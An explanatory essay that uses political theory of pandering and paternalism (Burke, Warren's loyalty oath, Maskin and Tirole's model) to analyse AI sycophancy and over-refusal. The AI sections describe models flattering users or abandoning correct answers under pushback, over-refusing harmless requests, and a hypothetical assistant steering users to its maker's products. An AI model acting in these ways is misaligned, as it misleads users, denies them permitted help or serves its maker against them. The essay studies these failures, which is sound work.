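# Pandering and Paternalism in AI Systems: What Political Representation Teaches

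## Delegates, trustees and the two failures

Pandering and paternalism are two ways in which someone who acts on behalf of other people can fail them. A representative who panders seeks people's approval by doing what they want, despite having reason to think it is against their interest. A paternalistic representative sets their wishes aside for their own good. Scholars call the person or group being represented the principal, so voters are the principal of an elected official and, by extension, a user is the principal of an AI system that works for them. The political argument over the two failures is at least 250 years old, while most research on their counterparts in AI dates from 2023 or later.

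What looks like pandering is well documented in California in 1950. The governor, Earl Warren, was a fairly liberal Republican who later became Chief Justice of the United States. As governor he also headed the Regents, the board that governs the University of California, which wanted every professor to swear that he or she was not a Communist. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Gov. Earl Warren Opposes University of California Loyalty Oath*, Warren came out against the oath on 28 February, though he added that Communists should not teach at the university. In June, The Harvard Crimson quoted Monroe Deutsch, the university's provost emeritus, who credited Warren and others with pointing out that Communists would take the oath without protest. In August the Regents voted 12 to 10 to give the remaining holdouts ten days to sign, and thirty-one people were dismissed, according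 to an essay from the UC Irvine School of Humanities. On 3 October, seven months after his statement and weeks before he faced the voters, Warren signed the Levering Act, which imposed an even more onerous anti-Communist oath on all public employees in the state.

The difference was that an election was near, according to Snyder's (2011) account of work by Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford. Warren's opponent, James Roosevelt, was making an issue of Communist infiltration, and polls showed that the public was frightened and favoured anti-Communist laws. Shotts says Warren's later writings show he knew the act violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

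Shotts's reading is more likely than the more charitable ones, though it relies on what Warren wrote afterwards. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, between Warren's two decisions, and he might honestly have come to think the danger was greater. The Regents' oath had also singled out professors as suspects, and he could have objected to that while accepting an oath for everyone. But neither explanation answers his practical objection that Communists would happily sign an oath, which applies to road engineers as much as to professors.

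### Burke and the delegate

Whatever his reasons, Warren acted as a delegate, a representative who does what the principal wants. A trustee instead does what he or she judges best for the principal. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. On 3 November 1774, Burke thanked the city's voters for electing him as one of their two members of Parliament, then explained why he would not take their orders.

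Burke was answering the other winner, Henry Cruger, a radical by the standards of the day. Cruger had just spoken in favour of binding instructions, by which constituents would tell their member how to vote. In Burke's paraphrase, Cruger held that a member's will ought to be subservient to that of the electors. There are good reasons to hold this view. The electors must live under the laws, the seat is theirs to give, and a member who may disregard them whenever his conscience prompts him has promised them very little. Burke described his own judgment as a trust from Providence and said he was "deeply answerable" for its abuse, but a Bristol merchant might reasonably have preferred him to answer to the electors.

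Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the electors' will ought to prevail. But he held that it is a matter of reason and judgment, and that voters who issue instructions reach a conclusion before the discussion has happened, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. He thought a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interest before his own. But he said that a member also owes them his judgment, and betrays them if he surrenders it whenever they disagree with him.

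Two arguments run together in the speech, and it helps to pull them apart. One is about knowledge. The editor of Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings*, a collection of Burke's shorter works, explains that Burke thought sound judgment possible only at the centre of government, with the information available there. On this argument a member who disregards Bristol's instructions may serve Bristol better. The other argument is about whose interests count. Parliament, for Burke, is the deliberative assembly of one nation and no "congress of ambassadors", so a member must resist a local interest that clearly conflicts with the good of everyone else. Here he disregards Bristol for Britain's sake, and Bristol may well lose by it. A reader can accept either argument without the other. The first also weakens as electors come to hear the debates for themselves, while the second does not depend on distance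 at all. (Later theorists, Hanna Pitkin and Andrew Rehfeld among them, have taken the choice between delegate and trustee apart much further.)

Burke put his principle into practice at Bristol. According to the editorial note printed with his speech, he acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues, which caused so much discontent that he withdrew from the poll in 1780. He then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Before Bristol he had sat for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and did as Verney told them. Burke therefore began and ended his parliamentary career in seats controlled by lords. A representative who does not have to please voters may still have to please someone else, though this does not refute Burke's principle.

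### Pandering and responsiveness

Burke warned his listeners against the "perilous extremes of servile compliance, or wild popularity", and promised not to flatter them. Political scientists have since defined pandering more precisely. In a 2001 paper that Snyder quotes, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts say that policymakers pander when they carry out a policy that voters think is best for them, even though the policymakers know that a different policy would be better. For most purposes, it is enough that the official has good reason to think another policy would be better.

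This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which a politician "panders" by doing almost anything popular. Following public opinion is responsiveness, which is often what elections are for. Voters know things that officials do not, such as how a new tax is affecting their shops or which buses fail to arrive. An official is not pandering when she changes her mind because she has learned something from voters, or when she defers to the public on a question where she has no view of her own.

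Cruger's kind of delegate is a harder case. Suppose he votes as his electors instruct, against his own opinion, because he believes the decision is rightfully theirs. Bristol gets the same policy that a panderer would have given it, but the delegate is not seeking approval. He could tell the electors that he thinks they are wrong and that the decision is theirs, which a panderer could not say without risking their approval. Burke would still have called the vote a betrayal, but he and Cruger disagreed about who has the authority to decide. An honest delegate and an honest trustee can both object to a representative who tells voters whatever keeps him in his seat.

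The narrow definition makes pandering hard to observe. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999 for a 2004 study of how presidents respond to public opinion. Researchers can use such data to show that presidents move with the polls. To show that presidents pandered, they would also need to know what the presidents privately thought of the proposals, and few politicians leave as clear a record of their private views as Warren did. In formal models, researchers avoid this problem by stipulating what the official knows.

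### Two kinds of override

The opposite failure begins with override, in which a representative, for whatever reason, sets aside what the principal wants. A governor might veto a popular tax cut because she expects it to close hospitals that the same voters rely on. Her veto would be paternalism, meaning override for the principal's own good. If she vetoed the cut because a large donor asked her to, that would be self-serving override, which serves the representative or whoever controls the representative.

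Burke's argument from the national interest fits neither description. A member who votes against Bristol for the sake of the rest of the country is protecting other people, and so is an AI system that refuses to help a man track down a former partner who is hiding from him. Such a refusal may be wrong in a given case, but it makes little sense to call it paternalistic, because it isn't meant for the man's own good.

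Political scientists have mostly worried about self-serving override, in which officials look after donors, parties, friends or themselves. Critics of AI systems have mostly complained of paternalism, typically over-refusal, in which a model declines or waters down a harmless request, such as a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. The difference is understandable, since a chatbot, unlike a legislator, has no career or money of its own. But the company behind the chatbot has commercial interests, and an assistant that steered users toward the company's own paid products would be a clear case of self-serving override.

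Self-dealing and sincere paternalism call for different remedies. The usual tools against self-dealing are disclosure of interests, audits, competition and the threat of dismissal, which make betrayal easier to detect or give the representative more to lose by it. They do little about a sincere paternalist. She has no conflict of interest to disclose, and threatening to dismiss her for unpopular decisions gives her a reason to pander. The limits that restrain her are agreement in advance about which decisions belong to the principal, a duty to give reasons, and a final say for the person whose life it is. Those limits are weak protection against a crook, who can do plenty of damage within the area everyone agrees is his to run.

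Choosing the remedy therefore requires diagnosing the failure, which the principal is badly placed to do. Voters see a veto, but not whether the hospital forecast or the donor's telephone call led to it.

### Training on human approval

This argument applies to AI systems because of how developers train them. To build a chat model, a developer first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer therefore asks people to read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, many thousands of times. From these choices the developer builds a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate any answer. The developer then adjusts the chat model in small steps so that its answers earn higher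 predicted ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the best-known form of training on human approval.

The method works well when people like the answers that are good for them. But raters can reward only what they notice. They may prefer a fluent answer that agrees with their own mistake to a correct one that contradicts it, and they usually choose before anyone has acted on the advice and found out whether it was sound. Over many rounds, the training favours whatever pleased the raters, accurate or not, even if no engineer intended this. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that calls the problem reward misspecification, meaning that the training rewards answers people react to favourably when the developer wanted accurate ones. A model trained this way clearly resembles an official who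 needs votes, though how far the resemblance goes is a separate question.

### What counts as sycophancy

The result is usually called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the evidence warrants. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people insincerely and for personal gain. Recent AI research has mostly dropped insincerity and gain from the definition, as Ye and colleagues note, because in most studies researchers can't observe what a model intends. They look for a pattern in its answers instead.

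This makes sycophancy a looser notion than pandering, which requires that the representative have reason to know better. The two nearly coincide in one common test, in which a model answers a question correctly, the user objects without offering new evidence, and the model switches to a wrong answer. Like Warren's February statement, the first answer is evidence that the better option was available all along. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one after an objection is not a fault and corresponds to responsiveness. In 2025, Katherine Atwell and colleagues tried to draw the line exactly by measuring how much further a model moves toward the user's stated view than a perfectly rational reasoner would on the same evidence. Their definition also covers questions without a known answer, but it leaves room for dispute over what the perfectly rational reasoner would conclude.

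Other researchers drew different distinctions. Ye and colleagues read 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours they described along two dimensions. One is whether the model responds to the user's position (claims, opinions, values) or to the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings). The other is whether it responds explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. The table gives a typical behaviour for each combination and the number of papers that covered it; many covered several.

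| What the model responds to | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position: claims that can be checked | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44 papers) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Endorses the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Selects evidence or omits alternatives in the user's favour (16) |
| Person: traits | Praises the user's intelligence, character or work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers the standard applied (1) |
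| Person: emotions | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) | Puts comfort first and avoids unwelcome criticism (5) |

Researchers have mostly studied sycophancy on questions with known answers, because it is the easiest kind to score. This focus affects which models look worst. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark built around factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation and acceptance of a user's framing in personal advice. Both results can be right, because the two benchmarks measure different behaviours under the same name.

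Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. That figure may be a little high, because 47 of the respondents had written papers in the review, and people seldom devote their research to a problem they consider trivial. Large majorities also agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the main cause (88.7%) and that users prefer sycophantic answers (74.5%). These are informed opinions, but experiments can test both claims more directly.

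The experts agreed much less about particular behaviours. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average over all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.96, but averaging so many people produces a high figure almost automatically. Some of the disagreement may come from the rating scale, since five respondents said afterwards that they had been unsure what its negative end meant. Still, most of these experts study the subject for a living, and any two of them could differ widely over whether a given answer was sycophantic.

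Experts rated behaviours concerning the user's position about equally sycophantic whether they were explicit (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). For behaviours concerning the user as a person, explicit ones averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14, which is close to neutral. Unwarranted praise, for example, scored 1.74, while language that conveys deference scored 0.21. With only 24 behaviours in the survey, the statistical evidence for this contrast is moderate (p = 0.027), and the choice of behaviours could have affected the result. A California bill, SB 1119, instead defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on the user's autonomy and choices, but doesn't specify which behaviours have that effect.

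The experts' doubts about softened criticism seem well founded. Suppose a woman shows a model her first novel, and the model leaves out the most damaging criticism. If she was hoping for praise and the omission supplied it, the model did something close to pandering. If she had asked for an unsparing opinion and the model withheld it to protect her feelings, it overrode her request for her own good, which is paternalism. The response could be identical in both cases, so someone who saw only the response could not tell which failure had occurred, or whether a kind and tactful reader would have written the same thing.

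A single answer can both flatter a user and talk down to her, so pandering and paternalism are not opposite ends of a scale with a safe point in the middle. Good intentions are not enough to prevent these failures. Burke's did not keep him in agreement with his constituents in Bristol, and Warren, who seems to have understood what was wrong with a loyalty oath, signed one anyway. Making a representative less dependent on approval reduces the incentive to pander but leaves more room to override people's wishes. Can any representative, whether an official or an AI system, avoid both failures?

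## Why officials who need votes follow mistaken opinion

Whether a representative can avoid both failures depends partly on what the people who keep or dismiss her can see. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used a small mathematical model of public decisions to compare three arrangements. Voters can settle a question themselves (direct democracy), leave it to an official who must then face re-election, or leave it to an official whom nobody can remove. Maskin and Tirole call the irremovable official a judge, because American federal judges serve for life, but most of their conclusions also apply to appointed bureaucrats. Pandering arises in the model even though the voters reason without error and most of the officials want what is good for voters.

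### Four numbers

The model has two periods, and in each one someone must choose between two actions. The right action is the one fully informed voters would choose. A right decision is worth 1 to voters and a wrong one 0, so they can get at most 2 in total.

The popular action is the one voters lean towards, and **p** is the chance that it is right. Because voters lean towards it, p is at least one half. For technical questions, such as how much capital a bank should hold, p will be low, and it will be higher for familiar questions and matters of basic values. p is not the share of voters who favour the action, since every voter might favour something that has only a 55% chance of being right.

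The official knows which action is right. With probability π, also at least one half, she is congruent, meaning she wants what voters would want if they knew what she knows. Otherwise she wants the opposite. Voters cannot tell which type of official they have. A noncongruent official may be doing favours for an interest group or may sincerely hold a different idea of what is good, but her reason does not affect the calculation.

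The approval motive, **δ**, is the value to the official of staying in office divided by the value of getting her way on the present decision. Suppose she gains G from choosing the action she prefers and R from being in office, and discounts the future by a factor β. If she stays for the second period, she gains R and gets to choose again, so δ = β(G + R)/G. When δ is above 1, she would rather give way now and stay than do what she thinks best and leave.

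An official doesn't have to be a careerist to reach that point. With β at 0.9, an official who cares eight times as much about the decision as about the perks of office has a δ slightly above 1, because most of what she would lose with her seat is the chance to decide the next question. A governor reasons this way when she signs a bad bill so that she can stay in office to sign a good one.

The last number, **q**, is the chance of feedback, which means that voters learn before they vote again whether the first decision was right. In November 1950 Californians could see that Earl Warren had signed the Levering Act, but they could hardly have known whether it worked. The simplest starting point is a q of zero, where voters see what the official did but not how it turned out.

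### Three ways to decide, without feedback

Under direct democracy, voters choose the popular action in both periods and are right with probability p each time, so they can expect 2p right decisions. A judge does not face election and follows her own preference in both periods. Her preference suits voters with probability π, so they can expect 2π right decisions. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.8, voters can expect 1.2 right decisions under direct democracy and 1.6 with a judge.

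An elected official with δ below 1 also follows her own preference in the first period, so the first decision is right with probability π. But her choice now gives voters a clue about her. A congruent official picks the popular action when it is right, which happens with probability p. A noncongruent official picks it when it is wrong, with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that an official who chose the popular action is congruent is

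πp / [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)],

which is about 0.86 in the example. For an official who chose the unpopular action, the same calculation gives about 0.73. Voters know nothing about the challenger, who is therefore congruent with probability 0.8. So they re-elect the official if she did the popular thing and dismiss her if she did not.

The second period follows from this. With probability πp the official is congruent and has chosen the popular action, so she stays and is right again. With probability π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p voters dismiss her, and her replacement is right with probability π. (A noncongruent official who survives gets the second decision wrong and adds nothing.) The total over both periods is

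π + πp + π[π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p] = π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)],

or 1.632 in the example.

If δ is above 1, the official will not risk her seat, so she chooses the popular action in the first period whatever she knows. That action is right with probability p. Voters learn nothing about her from a choice she would have made anyway, so the second decision, which she makes with no further election ahead, is right with probability π. The total over both periods is p + π.

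| Who decides | Expected right decisions, out of 2 | With p = 0.6, π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 2p | 1.2 |
| Judge | 2π | 1.6 |
| Elected official, δ above 1 | p + π | 1.4 |
| Elected official, δ below 1 | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.632 |

An elected official who always panders gives voters the same result as direct democracy in the first period and as a judge in the second. Her overall performance is the average of the two, so it falls below the higher of them whenever they differ. If officials are a better guide than opinion (π above p), voters would do better to let a judge decide both times, and if opinion is the better guide, they would do better to decide both questions themselves.

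Elections do modestly better than judges when the approval motive is weak. An elected official with δ below 1 makes the same first decision as a judge, but voters can then replace an official who looks noncongruent. In the example, this is worth 0.032 of a right decision. Elections have a much wider margin over direct democracy. With π at 0.8, voters would do better on their own only if p were above about 0.86.

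Because δ compares office with the decision at hand, the same official can pander on one question and not on another. A decision about going to war offers her an unusually large legacy, so she gains more from choosing well now, and δ falls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that such decisions are better left to elected officials than to judges, though a referendum may be better still. Making office worth less also lowers δ. In *Term limits and electoral accountability*, Smart and Sturm (2013) found in their own model that term limits can benefit voters because officials with less to gain from re-election act more on their private preferences, which reveals more about them.

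### Why voters reward the wrong thing

Voters can have reason to dismiss an official who disagrees with them, even when she knows more than they do and is probably on their side. In the example, an official who made the unpopular choice on her own judgment has a 73% chance of being on the voters' side. They dismiss her because an untried challenger has an 80% chance. By this reasoning, section one's governor, who vetoed a tax cut to save the hospitals, would lose her seat even if no voter thought a donor had probably bought her.

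Voters would be better off if they could promise to ignore the official's choice when they vote, but the promise is not credible. If officials believed it and acted on their own judgment, their choices would again be informative, and voters would want to use that information. Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, calls this a "delegate trap". Voters also cannot rely on every official to behave as the trustee Burke described. If all officials chose the right action regardless of their own preferences, voters could not tell from the action who was congruent. A noncongruent official could then get her way on at least one kind of question without being any more likely to lose her seat.

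Maskin and Tirole did find a rule that would remove the temptation to pander. Voters would always dismiss an official who made the unpopular choice, but would keep one who made the popular choice only with probability 1/δ. An official would then gain no more by pandering than by following her own judgment, and the election would still weed out some noncongruent officials. But with δ at 2, voters would have to dismiss half of the officials they had good reason to keep, and a constitution is unlikely to make them do it.

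Woon tested whether people behave like this by having 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, play the game for money, with p at 0.6 and π at 0.8. Each played 15 rounds as a politician and 15 as a voter, with a new random partner each round. Re-election was worth either three or seven times as much to the politician as getting the preferred policy. Voters saw only the policy before they voted.

Voters did roughly what the theory predicts, re-electing 87% of politicians who chose the popular policy and 55% of those who chose the unpopular one. Politicians pandered less than it predicts. Congruent politicians who knew that the popular policy was wrong chose it in only 19% of 520 cases, and 59% of subjects never pandered. When re-election was worth three times as much as the policy, not pandering was sensible, because voters re-elected so many politicians who made unpopular choices that pandering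 was not worth it. When re-election was worth seven times as much, pandering would have earned a politician about 150 points a round on average, against 123 for doing the right thing, but most still did not pander. As a result, voters did better than the theory predicts. Under the experiment's payoffs, a politician who always pandered would have given them 140 points, but they could actually expect about 155, close to the 160 that a judge would have given them.

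This is evidence that pandering isn't automatic, but it is weaker evidence about officials than about students. In the sessions with the larger prize, congruent politicians pandered in 11% of early opportunities and 25% of late ones, while voters became less forgiving of the unpopular choice. The students had only two hours to learn this behavior, and officials have much longer. Unlike in the laboratory, officials who ignore the incentive to pander also tend to lose their seats to people who don't.

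Woon then offered subjects a large bonus and let each choose the arrangement that would determine it. The judge offered the highest expected payoff, and 39% chose it. Another 30% kept the elected politician, mostly because they were used to the rules, and 30% chose to decide for themselves, which was worth only 120 points. Of this last group, 54% said they wanted to control the outcome or make their own choice. Some of them wrongly thought that control would earn them more, but people may also want to decide for themselves even when they know it will earn them less. The model measures only whether decisions are right and leaves out that wish.

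Evidence from real offices is harder to interpret. Maskin and Tirole cite work by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that consumers pay less for electricity in American states that elect their utility regulators than in states that appoint them. Elections evidently change what regulators do. But it is impossible to tell from the price alone whether a low price is a popular mistake that leaves the grid short of investment or what a well-informed customer would ask for.

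### The hybrid

Voters can combine electing an official with deciding for themselves. Maskin and Tirole also considered a hybrid in which an official makes the first decision and then faces an election. If voters dismiss her, they decide the second question by direct vote instead of appointing a successor.

Suppose δ is below 1, so that the official follows her own preference in the first period. The first decision is right with probability π, and with probability πp the official is congruent, has done the popular thing, and stays to be right again. So far this is the same as an ordinary election. The difference comes when voters dismiss her, with probability π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p. The second decision is then right with probability p, where with a new official it would have been right with probability π. The total is

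π + πp + p[π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p] = π + 2πp + p² − 2πp².

When p is 0.62 and π is 0.6, the hybrid yields about 1.267 right decisions, compared with 1.258 for an ordinary elected official, 1.24 for direct democracy and 1.2 for the judge. The hybrid does best because voters use the official's expertise first, keep her if her choice makes her look trustworthy, and fall back on their own opinion only when it is a better guide than a new official would be.

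The hybrid beats all three alternatives only under narrow conditions. If p is below π, a new official is more likely to be right than a direct vote, and an ordinary election works best. If p is far above π, voters should decide for themselves from the start. With π at 0.6, by the formulas, the hybrid is best only while p is between 0.6 and about 0.65, and in the worked example it produces about 0.01 more right decisions than the elected official. When δ is above 1, the hybrid loses this advantage because the official avoids dismissal by doing the popular thing.

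Maskin conceded in lecture slides on the same model, *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?* (2010), that the hybrid's advantage may be partly an artefact. The model ends after the second period, so voters lose nothing by giving up the chance to observe a new official. In a real political system there is always another election, so that chance keeps its value. The threat of a direct vote may also make officials work less. In Prato and Strulovici's *Direct Democracy, Political Delegation, and Responsibility Substitution* (2010), officials must put effort into searching for good policies. When voters can easily correct a mistake themselves, officials search less, and voters find it harder to tell which officials are competent. The published version, *The hidden cost of direct democracy* (2017), describes the result as a negative spiral. Having the option of a direct vote may therefore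 make voters need it more often.

### What feedback changes

When q is above zero, voters sometimes learn whether the first decision was right. This changes nothing for direct democracy, or for the judge, whom voters cannot remove. An elected official with a weak approval motive also behaves the same, though voters can better tell whether she is congruent. The large changes occur when δ is above 1, which is the worst case for elections when voters get no feedback.

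A congruent official who knows that the popular action is wrong can pander or do the right thing. Getting her way is worth 1 to her, keeping her seat is worth δ, and voters learn the truth with probability q. If she panders, she keeps her seat unless voters learn the truth, so her expected payoff is δ(1 − q). If she does the right thing, she gains 1 immediately and keeps her seat only if voters learn that she was right, for an expected total of 1 + δq. Pandering is worth more only when δ(1 − 2q) is greater than 1. Universal pandering therefore cannot last if voters learn the truth at least half the time, however much officials want to stay in office.

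Noncongruent officials need a stronger incentive to make the right choice, because each gains 1 by making the wrong one. With probability q, such an official is caught and loses something worth δ. If δq is greater than 1, she can do better by choosing rightly, and the model then has an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing) in which every official makes the right choice in the first period. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", because officials are courting the better-informed voters of the future. It is not pandering in the sense used here, since the choice is in the voters' interest. The wish for approval that made officials follow mistaken opinion now makes them resist it, and the stronger that wish is, the less feedback is needed.

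With moderate feedback, when δq is below 1, there is an equilibrium with only partial discipline. Congruent officials do the right thing even when it is unpopular. A noncongruent official does the right thing only when it is popular, and then only some of the time. If p is 0.6, she does so in a third of those cases. At that rate, both types of official make the popular choice equally often, so voters without feedback have no reason to prefer officials who make it.

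For an official whose δ is 2, with the same p and π as before, the formulas give the following totals. The judge's total is 1.6 in every case.

| Feedback (q) | First decision by the elected official | Expected right decisions, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the popular action | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | Right if congruent; if noncongruent, right only occasionally | 1.69 |
| 0.8 | Always the right action | 1.80 |

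Voters get less than 2 even in the best case. When every official behaves well before the election, voters cannot tell from their behaviour who is congruent, so one official in five is still noncongruent in the second period and does as she likes. Moderate feedback improves conduct less but exposes more of the noncongruent officials.

When the approval motive is strong, with δ at 7 and q at 0.3, both universal pandering and universal good conduct are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what officials and voters expect of each other. Maskin and Tirole also note in two footnotes that the high-feedback result weakens if officials of different generations overlap, so that there is no final period. Noncongruent officials then no longer always choose rightly, even when δq is greater than 1, and behave much as they do under moderate feedback. Good feedback therefore probably improves officials'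 conduct, but it may not make all of them choose rightly.

How much feedback voters get depends partly on how institutions are designed. Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators, such as the office that audits federal spending for the US Congress, can be understood as raising q. They also suggest that these evaluators should not face election, since an evaluator who needs votes may pander too. Their later paper, *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, models an official who spends money on interest groups to signal that she shares their concerns. The deficit grows if voters cannot easily see how the spending affects it. If they can see the effect but do not know how free-spending she is by nature, needing votes may make her more frugal than an official who never faces election.

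### Studying opinion instead of the problem

So far, officials have known the right answer without any work. Suppose instead that finding it takes an amount c of time and effort, and that an official who doesn't do this work knows no more than voters do. A judge who doesn't do the work will pick the popular action and get what she wants with probability p. If she does the work, she is certain to get what she wants, so the work is worth doing when (1 − p)G is greater than c.

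A congruent official who faces re-election has less reason to do research. Research is useful to her only if it shows that the popular action is wrong, and if she acts on that finding she loses her seat. She therefore does the research only if δ < 1 − c/[(1 − p)G], where δ now counts the value of staying in office net of the cost of researching the next decision. If p is 0.6, G is 10 and c is 2, the judge does the research, because (1 − p)G is 4 and the cost is only 2. The elected official does it only if her δ is below 0.5. With a δ of 0.7, she would act on the truth if someone told her, but she won't do the research to find it.

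This official takes the popular action without knowing it is wrong, so she isn't quite a panderer in the strict sense. Her ignorance doesn't make voters any better off, and it makes the failure harder to detect, because her files contain no suppressed report and a search of her private papers, like the one that exposed Warren, would find nothing.

An official with δ above 1 badly needs to know what voters think. If she is unsure which action they favour, she will pay for polls if they are cheap enough, while a judge would not pay for them at all. In the model this money is wasted, because knowing what voters believe does not help anyone find the right answer. Maskin and Tirole admit that this may exaggerate the case against elections, since an official who asks voters what they think can also learn something about the problem. The conclusion is strongest for technical questions on which the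 public has little private knowledge, and Maskin and Tirole would leave such questions to judges or appointed officials.

### The assumptions that carry the results

The comparisons depend most on the assumption that officials know more than voters and that voters know this. If officials knew no more than voters, direct democracy would lose nothing by comparison, and disagreement between an official and the public would no longer be evidence that anyone is mistaken. The comparisons also depend heavily on the official's pride of authorship, meaning that she gets satisfaction from a good decision only if she makes it herself. An official who would be nearly as pleased if her successor made it has less to lose by leaving office, and so has a lower δ.

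When δ is above 1 and there is no feedback, universal pandering is not the only equilibrium. Officials could also all choose the unpopular action, with voters punishing anyone who chose the popular one. Maskin and Tirole rule this out with the mild and quite believable assumption that a few officials always follow their convictions. Among those few, the popular choice is better evidence of congruence, so voters would start rewarding it and the other officials would switch to it.

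Changing the nature of the contest matters more. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the challenger is chosen at random. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) instead describes two candidates who each have private information and compete by choosing platforms. In that contest, wanting to win need not lead candidates to pander. It can instead lead them to give too much weight to their private information, and in one version of the model voters would benefit if candidates deferred a little more to public opinion. The claim that people who need votes will follow mistaken opinion is therefore true of an incumbent whom voters judge by her record, but need not be true of every election.

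Pandering persists in other extensions but takes different forms. In *The Unelected Hand?* (2024), bureaucrats can interfere with a politician's proposals, yet in some equilibria good politicians still propose policies they know to be worse in order to show voters that they are good. In *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, legislators discuss the evidence in private and then choose a policy together. Under some conditions, they misreport their own evidence to persuade colleagues to choose the popular option. Burke's defence of the trustee relied on deliberation in Parliament, but in this model the need for votes corrupts that deliberation.

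The basic model also assumes that voters share one interest, which leaves out Burke's other argument, about Bristol and the nation. Maskin and Tirole relax this assumption by dividing voters into a majority and a minority, each of which knows what it wants. Whose interest should prevail is still uncertain, because it depends on how much each side stands to lose. A judge is best when the majority's wishes are likely to seriously harm the minority, and direct democracy is best when that danger is small. In between, an elected official can be the best compromise, but only if her approval motive is weak. If it is strong, she sides with the majority before the election, even if she wants to balance both interests.

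In all these versions of Maskin and Tirole's model, voters are unsure whether the official shares their interests, but they never doubt her ability. If they did, she might have reason to defy them in order to look competent.

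## When officials defy voters for their own ends

In the 2001 paper that defined pandering, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts assumed that every official wants what voters want, and that officials differ only in how well they can tell a good policy from a bad one. Voters judge the incumbent's ability by the policy he chose and, if they find out in time, by how it turned out. Officials in this model sometimes pander, as they do in Maskin and Tirole's. But some win votes by defying the public when they have good reason to, and others defy the public even though they think the public is right.

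### Looking able

Suppose again that the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right. An able official always knows which policy is right. A less able one is right 70% of the time if he follows his own information, so he does better than if he followed public opinion. Voters think there is a 50% chance that the incumbent is able.

If every official acts on his own information, an able one picks the popular policy 60% of the time and a less able one 54% of the time. The popular policy is usually right, so less able officials make most of their mistakes by rejecting it. An unpopular choice is therefore a mild sign of incompetence. By Bayes' rule, it lowers the chance that the incumbent is able from 50% to about 47%, while a popular choice raises that chance to about 53%. If voters learn that he was right, the chance rises to 59% whichever policy he chose. If they learn that he was wrong,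 it falls to zero, because able officials make no mistakes.

How voters respond depends on the challenger. The table covers a less able official whose information favours the unpopular policy, so he is 61% sure it is right. Voters have a 50% chance of learning the truth before the election.

| Challenger's chance of being able | Whom voters keep | Re-election after the unpopular choice | Re-election after the popular choice |
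|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Anyone they have not caught in a mistake | 80% | 70% |
| 51% | After a popular choice, anyone they have not caught in a mistake; after an unpopular one, only someone they know was right | 30% | 70% |
| 55% | Only someone they know was right | 30% | 20% |

Against a weak challenger, the official can lose only if voters catch him in a mistake, so his best course is to avoid making one. Against a strong challenger he is on his way out unless he can show that he was right, and again he does best by following his information. In both races an unpopular policy that he believes in improves his chances. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts called this true leadership, and in their model it takes no courage. (If the challenger's chance of being able is above 59%, even a vindicated official loses, and he might as well do what he thinks best.)

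The official is tempted to pander in the close race. If he believes with probability r that the unpopular policy is right, and voters learn the truth with probability q, he keeps his seat with probability 1 − qr if he panders and qr if he follows his own view. Pandering therefore improves his chances whenever q is below 1/(2r). An official who is certain stops being tempted once voters learn the truth half the time. Maskin and Tirole's formula gives the same threshold for an official who cares about almost nothing but office. A less certain official needs more feedback to keep him from pandering, and one who is only 61% sure remains tempted until q reaches about 82%.

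Less able officials cannot all pander, though, because voters would then begin to treat the popular choice as a sign of low ability. In one equilibrium of the example, less able officials who favour the unpopular policy pander about 8% of the time, while able officials never do. These figures are based only on the incentive to win re-election. Officials in the model also care about the policy itself, which gives them another reason to be honest.

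How close the race is may depend on luck as much as on ability. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, extended the model to include shocks that an official can foresee but not prevent. His starting point was Georgia, whose currency, the lari, fell sharply against the dollar from late 2014. Many Georgians earned lari and owed dollars, and they turned against the ruling party, although an independent central bank was responsible for the currency. In the extended model, voters notice how well off they are but cannot separate luck from policy. An official who foresees a very large shock, good or bad, does not pander, because his policy will not affect the election result. He does not pander before a small shock either. He may pander before a moderate bad shock as a gamble, since he will probably lose otherwise, and before a moderate good one as insurance in case his own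 information is wrong. Voters are no better off, and often worse off, when officials can foresee such shocks.

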